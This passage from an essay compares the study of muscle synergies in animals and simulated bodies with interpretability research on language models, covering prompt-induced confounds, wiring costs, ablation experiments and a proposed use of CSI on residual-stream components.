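Limb mechanics produce correlations between muscles, much as the wording and format of a prompt produce correlations between activations. Researchers may mistake either for the internal organisation of the controller, even though the cause is outside it. In both cases they can check by changing the outside influence and seeing what stays the same, which strengthens the analogy. Virtual surgeries change the effect of each muscle. With a language model, an experimenter can keep the task and replace the template, the language or the repeated instructions of an agent run.

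The remedy is easier to apply to language models than to animals. Researchers can't temporarily change a frog's skeleton, but they can give a model any text, including text it would never write itself. They can also alter simulated bodies. For example, a researcher could move a tendon in Arnold's hand, retrain the network, and check whether the old muscle groups persist, as they did in the monkeys with exchanged tendons.

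Physical constraints also favour modules in brains, but not in most artificial networks. Connections between neurons take up space and energy, and long connections use more of both than short ones. Placing neurons that communicate often close together reduces this use, which favours local groups with few connections between them. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron in a layer can take input from every coordinate of the residual stream, and no connection needs more resources than another. Some training methods penalise large weights, but they do not penalise a connection more for linking distant parts of the network.

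The analogy is weaker because language models lack the wiring costs of a nervous system, so evidence of modules in the spinal cord is not a reason to expect them in a language model. Language models could still have modules, but the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found must have another cause, such as the structure of the tasks or the text. These neurons need not be close together, so a search that groups neurons by position, as one might in the cortex, could easily miss them.

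### Recording everything and removing anything

Artificial networks are much easier to examine than brains. Barrett and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every unit in a network at once, read every connection, look up all of its training data, and remove any unit precisely. Neuroscientists can do none of this for a whole brain. An and colleagues add that no current technique can switch off a chosen synergy subspace in a living animal. Experiments with virtual surgeries and brain-computer interfaces instead change the effect of a pattern of activity.

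Researchers can test directly for a double dissociation in a language model, while a claim about modules in an animal may have to rest on indirect tests. They can therefore expect stronger evidence for claims about modules in a language model, though this difference doesn't make the two systems any more alike.

An exact ablation can still be hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues describe image classifiers that had either memorised their training pictures or learned rules that also worked on new ones. The networks that had memorised lost accuracy much faster as the experimenters deleted neurons. A large drop in accuracy may therefore reflect how a network learned rather than what the deleted part did.

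Simulated muscles allow two useful checks. One is to retrain a network after the ablation, as An and colleagues did. If it quickly recovers without the removed subspace, the original network relied on that subspace but the task doesn't require it. The other is to try the method on a controller whose modules are known, such as the one in *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, which has synergies by design. When that controller could also modify its synergies, an incompatible virtual surgery pushed its muscle activity further outside the original ones than the other disturbances did. Applying CSI before and after such a surgery would show whether it finds the right number of synergies and detects the change.

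Researchers could also apply CSI to language models. They would keep only the first $k$ components of the residual stream while the model writes, then score the finished answers. Each word would affect the next, as each movement of a body does, so small errors could build up or the model could correct them. The researchers would first have to hold the massive activations at their usual values to keep them from filling the leading components.
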